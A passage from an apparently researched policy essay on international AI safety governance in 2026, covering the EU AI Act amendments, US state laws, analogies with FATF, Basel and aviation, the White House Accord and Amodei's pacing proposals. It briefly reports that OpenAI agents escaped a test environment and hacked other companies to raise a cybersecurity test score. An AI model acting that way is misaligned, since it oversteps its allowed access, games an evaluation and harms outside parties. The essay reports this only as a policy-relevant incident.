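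Abiri's reply is persuasive for models that are easy to copy. It is weaker if a country can protect its models and restrict rivals' computing power, and recent American limits on chip access suggest that such restrictions slow Chinese developers. But a lead helps with safety only if the leader uses some of it for safety work, and a government that removes every rule to gain a lead cannot make developers do that work.

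### What the EU relaxed

The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act are the clearest recent case of lawmakers loosening the rules in a large market while worrying about competitiveness. The European Parliament passed them on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026).

The EU's Council of member governments approved the changes as a step towards "a more competitive European Union", in a statement carried by the EU's diplomatic service in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. It also promised greater legal certainty. The main changes were:

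| Rule | Change |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | Postponed to August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Exempt from direct application of the Act; the Commission can add requirements under machinery law |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | Grace period cut from six months to three |
| AI-made sexual images of real people without consent | New ban from December 2026 |

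The delay had a practical cause as well as a competitive one. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that companies needed. They had published only one by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

The EU left its main duties for general-purpose models in place and gave relief to companies, many of them European, that sell high-risk products. A race to keep frontier developers should have weakened the rules that apply to those developers. If the EU was trying to undercut other countries, it did so only modestly and mostly for companies other than frontier developers.

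### Why American states kept legislating

New York adopted a law similar to California's but with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, and Illinois added independent audits. If states were competing to host developers, we would expect the later ones to have passed weaker laws than California's, or none. Developers can't escape these laws by moving, so states have little to gain by passing weaker ones, and a developer that already complies in California can follow a similar law elsewhere at little extra cost. The states therefore ended up with fairly similar rules without any formal agreement, a mild version of Lancieri and colleagues' second outcome.

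New York softened its bill before it became law. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, and the final version allows up to $1 million. California's governor had also vetoed a stricter bill before the state passed its current law. Pressure from developers may explain some of this, so the later laws could be stricter than California's but still weaker than legislators wanted.

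Colorado retreated further, replacing its broad law on high-risk systems before it took effect. As in Europe, the rules that lawmakers cut back covered many ordinary businesses, while the rules for a few frontier developers survived. Local businesses have more influence over their legislators than frontier developers do, and they face higher costs relative to their size. Frontier rules may also have survived because they require less.

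The federal government has tried to override state laws, citing the race with China and the cost of complying with many different rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump signed an order setting up a task force to challenge state laws in court, but New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding the states.

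The effect of this kind of federal override, called pre-emption, would depend on what replaced the state laws. A strict national standard would give both governments in the earlier example the 14 they get from being strict, even if companies could move freely between them. A ban on state rules with no federal standard would leave both at 10, the same result as a race to the bottom, even if no company would have moved. Abiri quotes Google's request for a "unified national framework" for frontier models. Such a framework could be strict or lax.

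## Can safety standards bind developers in several countries at once?

In the earlier two-government example, both countries do better if both are strict, but neither can be sure the other will be. No world regulator can hold developers in different countries to one safety standard. But governments have spread common standards in aviation, shipping and finance, usually by making benefits such as landing rights or access to foreign banks depend on compliance.

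### Conditions on market access

A government with a large market can impose its standard on foreign companies without any other government's agreement, by banning sales from companies that don't comply. The EU does this for AI models and, under MiCA, for crypto services. A developer based outside the EU must usually appoint a representative there before offering a general-purpose model in the EU. The European Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules and, as a last resort, order it to withdraw the model.

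These powers work only on a company with something to lose in that market. Between 2022 and 2024, data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, about €90 million in total for collecting people's photos from the internet. Clearview, which has no office in the EU and says it has no customers there, called the Dutch fine unenforceable.

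OpenAI and Google earn too much in Europe to respond like that. But European officials can't easily check what happens inside a laboratory in San Francisco, so they rely heavily on documents the developer writes. If five large markets each wrote their own rules, developers would have no common standard.

### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check that a country had put minimum safety standards into law and had a regulator able to enforce them. Certified countries would ban imports of products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell AI chips to those countries.

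In one version of the plan, a certified country would require licences for three things:

- models trained with more than about 10^24 computing operations
- companies that use large amounts of compute for training
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips

The first and last of these thresholds are consistent with each other. An H100 chip can perform roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so 1,000 of them would need 10^24 / (4 × 10^17) = 2.5 million seconds, or about a month, to train a model that required a licence. They would need about eight years to reach the 10^26 operations in the American state laws. Trager and colleagues expected governments to have to adjust the numbers as training methods improved.

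The plan borrows from aviation. A UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and other governments decide what to do about the results. The United States can bar airlines from countries that fall short of the agency's standards. China accepts foreign flight crews' licences only if they meet the same standards. Shipping has a similar system, in which ports can detain ships from countries that break the rules.

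Trager and colleagues cite a study of international treaties that found those with a trade component were much more likely to have their intended effects. This is encouraging for the plan, but governments may attach trade terms mainly to agreements they already intend to keep.

Each country would prefer to let others punish a rule-breaker. The plan therefore allows certification to depend on enforcing the import ban, so a country that stopped enforcing it would lose its own certificate. However, the whole arrangement could collapse if one large member left. Suppose joining costs a country 10 and access to the entire world market for AI is worth 30. If the members account for 60% of that market, access is worth 18 and joining pays. If a member with 40% of the world market leaves, access to the remaining 20% is worth only 6, so the others have a reason to leave too. The United States could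 probably start such a collapse on its own.

The import ban would also be hard to apply. An aircraft is registered in a particular country, but a customs officer can't tell which AI model helped design a car. Inspections could leak trade secrets, so the plan leaves them to each developer's own government unless that government asks for help. No organisation yet certifies countries for AI safety.

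### Peer review and public lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989, does something close to this for money laundering. It publishes 40 recommendations for national laws and policies. Experts from other countries then grade each country's laws and separately judge whether its authorities achieve 11 practical outcomes. A country with serious gaps goes on a "grey list" until it completes an agreed plan, and the worst cases go on a blacklist.

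FATF can't fine anyone, but foreign banks treat customers from listed countries with more suspicion. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, International Monetary Fund, 2021) estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of a country's GDP. The problems that put a country on the list could have caused some of that fall.

The pressure has changed laws much more than practice. By 2022, 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented the recommendations, according to A&O Shearman's *Financial Action Task Force Publishes Report on Effectiveness of FATF Standards* (2022). About 52% of countries had the necessary laws for identifying who really owns a company, but only 9% met the test of effectiveness, according to Vixio's *More Work To Be Done, FATF Compliance Report Says*. JD Supra, a legal news service, summarised the finding by saying that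 120 countries had largely treated the reforms as a "check the box" exercise.

An AI standard would be just as easy to meet on paper. A country could copy New York's law in a few months, but its regulator might then never read an incident report. Assessors would therefore need to see evidence that the regulator had tested a model or penalised a developer.

### Bank rules written into national law

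The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, agrees on minimum standards that have no legal force in a jurisdiction until it writes them into its own law. The committee's first accord, in 1988, set the minimum capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) for international banks at 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. A bank with $100 million of ordinary business loans needed $8 million of capital.

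The Basel accord grew out of a 1987 deal between the United States and Britain. Japan had good reason to join because its banks wanted to do business in New York and London. Since 1991, American law has also let regulators stop a foreign bank from opening a branch if its home country doesn't supervise it properly. Countries therefore follow the Basel standards partly to secure their banks' access to foreign markets, even though the Basel Committee can't punish anyone.

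Members of the Basel Committee have mostly adopted its rules, but often late and with exceptions. In a 2014 review of capital rules, the Committee graded the United States "largely compliant" and the EU "materially non-compliant", but the EU faced no formal penalty. In 2025 the European Commission postponed some newer Basel rules on trading risks for a second time, to January 2027, because it did not want European banks to face them before American ones. Governments can therefore still undercut each other after agreeing on a common standard.

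Banks have also found ways to comply on paper. From 2004 the Committee allowed large banks to estimate risk with their own models. If a bank's model cut the risk weight on those business loans from 100% to 60%, the capital it needed fell from $8 million to $4.8 million without any change in the loans. In 2013 the Committee compared how 32 large banks rated similar loans. Differences in their estimates could move a bank's reported capital ratio up to two percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark. The Committee later set a minimum for banks using their own models, at 72.5% of the capital the standard formula requires.

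AI laws give developers even more discretion than banks had in using their own risk models. Under California's law and the EU's code of practice, a developer largely decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. The equivalent of the Basel floor would be a set of tests that every frontier model must pass, whatever its developer's own framework allows.

### Accepting another country's audits

Countries with different rules can spare companies repeated inspections by recognising each other's audits. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, regulators in the United States, Canada, Australia, Brazil and Japan can all use the same audit of a manufacturer. Each country keeps its own requirements, and the auditor checks them all in a single visit.

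But one poor audit misleads every country that relies on it. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. That approval allowed PIP to sell throughout the EU until French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010. Certifiers of electrical equipment try to prevent such failures by reviewing each other's work.

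An agreement between governments to accept each other's AI audits could be useful soon, since Illinois will require audits from 2028 and companies that signed the EU code must often bring in outside evaluators. But no government appears to have agreed to this, and auditors have no common test for deciding whether a frontier model is safe enough. Without a common test, mutual recognition would favor the country with the most lenient auditors.

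### Controlling the chips

Chip export controls can constrain a developer that sells nothing in the country imposing them. The United States can attach conditions to its export licences for advanced chips, such as security measures or limits on who may use the chips. A buyer that breaks these conditions risks being refused further chips.

These controls have slowed Chinese developers, despite large-scale smuggling. Washington has used them mainly to stay ahead of China, so they have not yet served as a safety standard. A foreign developer could not have learned from the H200 decision or the new limits on remote access which safety measures would earn it more chips.

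Countries would have to agree on who could buy chips and what terms would apply. Existing export-control groups for weapons technology have a "no undercut" policy, which stops a buyer from going to another member after one has refused to sell. For AI, the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan would have to take part because they supply essential machines, materials or manufacturing.

### How far the AI laws overlap

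None of these systems yet exists for frontier AI as a whole, but the EU and the three American states already ask developers for many of the same things:

| | EU (AI Act and code of practice) | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety framework | Sent to the AI Office | Published |
| Report on each new frontier model | Sent to the AI Office | Published |
| Serious incidents | Reported to the AI Office | Reported to officials |
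| Outside checks | External evaluators, with exceptions | Audits in Illinois only, from 2028 |
| Main risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, large-scale manipulation | The first three |

A developer could write one framework and adapt it for all four governments. Developers' frameworks might still differ on the most important points, since one developer could promise to stop training at a certain level of risk while a rival set the level much higher, and both could comply. The EU also covers more models. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is subject to the full duties in the EU but to none under the state laws.

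The overlap came about without a treaty. The Council of Europe's binding convention on AI, opened for signature in 2024, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law but sets no tests for frontier models. Governments have otherwise relied on promises. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, pledged to publish safety frameworks before a summit the following February. Zhipu was not on the list of companies with such policies that the research group METR compiled in March 2025.

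### The White House Accord

The latest promises cover only American companies. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord calls for four levels of safety checks at each company, some by outsiders and some by independent board members, and mentions possible future laws.

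The Accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on these, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house safety team | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
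| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline, so a company could meet every deadline it faces before anyone has examined a model. The FATF results suggest that outsiders should judge the Accord by what the auditors find and whether companies change anything as a result.

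The Accord could still affect people abroad. If an audit leads OpenAI to strengthen a safeguard in a model, users in Brazil will probably get the stronger version too. But the Accord gives Brazil no right to demand the safeguard, and OpenAI could drop it later.

### "Pacing the Frontier" and Amodei's proposals

Many people who build frontier models want governments to prepare for stronger measures. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026)). It asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026)), but did not commit anyone to slowing down.

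A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the incident made OpenAI pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A single company can pause like this, but its competitors can use that time to catch up.

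Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the letter and then proposed a plan. In September he asked companies to admit outside evaluators with the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry to manage the pace of AI together, and the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, set out five principles for legislation:

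- risk assessments
- testing and audits
- evaluators working inside companies
- speed limits on AI that improves itself
- government power to pace the most advanced development

Under the speed limits, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Suppose a developer would otherwise produce such a model every six months and could do nothing useful during a 75-day wait. Four generations would then take about 34 months instead of 24. A rival in a country without the limits could gain ten months, so the plan depends heavily on either an agreement with China or export controls that keep Chinese developers behind.

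Axios reported that David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was seeking rules that would protect it from competition. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and argues against trusting the industry to regulate itself.

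Parts of the plan would benefit Anthropic, which already does several of the things it wants the law to require. Export controls also hold back its Chinese competitors. The speed limits look less self-interested, since they would restrict the leading developers first, including Anthropic. Lawmakers could reduce the risk of regulatory capture by exempting small developers and letting independent officials set the tests, and Amodei's motives matter less if Anthropic doesn't write the detailed rules.

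### China's position

China says it supports international AI rules but wants developing countries and the United Nations to have a large role in making them. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. China's domestic rules are binding but focus largely on the content public chatbots may generate.

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). They also planned a dialogue on AI by November. The channel could stop an accident from turning into a military crisis, but it doesn't require developers in either country to test a model or hold one back.

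China would gain less from a certification scheme than most countries would. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for buying advanced chips but not sufficient, because governments also restrict chips for strategic reasons. If China adopted the standards and still couldn't buy the chips, it would take on the burdens of joining without one of the main benefits.

### What is binding in December 2026

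| Measure | Legal status |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | Binding; the Commission can fine developers |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary; one way to show compliance with the Act |
| California's law | Binding |
| New York's and Illinois's laws | Binding from January 2027; Illinois's audits from 2028 |
| White House Accord | Voluntary |
| "Pacing the Frontier" and Amodei's plan | Proposals; Anthropic follows parts of the plan voluntarily |
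| US–China incident channel | A political agreement that places no duties on developers |

Only the EU and California can currently penalise a developer for breaking a safety rule written for frontier models. New York and Illinois will be able to do so from January 2027. All four can regulate foreign developers mainly when those developers sell within their borders, so two kinds of model remain largely outside their control.

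### Models that companies keep for themselves

A developer can use a powerful model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it. OpenAI's agents, which no one had bought, broke into other companies' systems during a test. A developer might also use its best model to write code and design the next one, which is why Amodei's speed limits apply before a product reaches the market.

Rules that apply only when a model is put on the market are poorly suited to internal use. According to the AI Act's preamble, a model is not on the market if a company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. It is unclear whether this covers a model that helps to build the next commercial model. China's rules for generative AI exempt models that aren't offered to the Chinese public. California does better by requiring companies to summarize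 the risks from internal use, but the state has to trust what they write.

Two of the proposals would give governments more information. Trager and colleagues' licences would require data centres to report when customers were training frontier models, which would reveal a large training run even if the developer never sold the result. Under the other proposal, evaluators inside the company could see how it used the model afterwards. Both proposals depend on the government where the data centre or laboratory is located, so a developer's home country matters more for them than its customers do.

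International standards are even harder to apply to military models. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and similar exceptions appear in other countries' laws, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). The rules for such systems are often unpublished, so other countries can't tell whether any exist. Trager and colleagues left military AI out of their plan because they expected progress on it to be slower.

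### Models that anyone can copy

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back. People can copy the files, run them in any country and retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A fine may deter the developer from publishing the next model, but it has no effect on the copies.

Compute thresholds can miss such models. DeepSeek's V3, which the Chinese company published in December 2024, uses about 37 billion parameters to process each token, or piece of text, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A standard estimate multiplies these two numbers together and then by six, giving about 3.3 × 10^24 training operations. That is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American states'. Newer models may be larger, but a capable model can fall below both thresholds.

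Rules therefore have to apply before a developer publishes a model, when a government can still require tests or a delay. They will work only if the developer's own government imposes them, or if the developer has enough business abroad to fear foreign penalties. Governments could also order cloud companies and download sites to remove a dangerous model. That would make the model harder for most people to use, although a determined group could still share it privately.

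Even developers that worry about misuse don't agree that governments should ban open weights. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic did not sign a July 2026 open letter praising the open-source tradition, but said it had never advocated a ban. Open weights let independent researchers study a model and let companies run it without depending on an American or Chinese supplier. Banning all open-weight models would give up those benefits to stop a much smaller number of dangerous ones.

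Trager and colleagues suggest that the major powers share an interest in keeping small groups from using open models to threaten them. The United States and China could therefore agree to test whether a model can help with biological weapons before either country allows a developer to publish its weights. Such an agreement would burden China more, because its leading developers publish their weights more often than American ones do.
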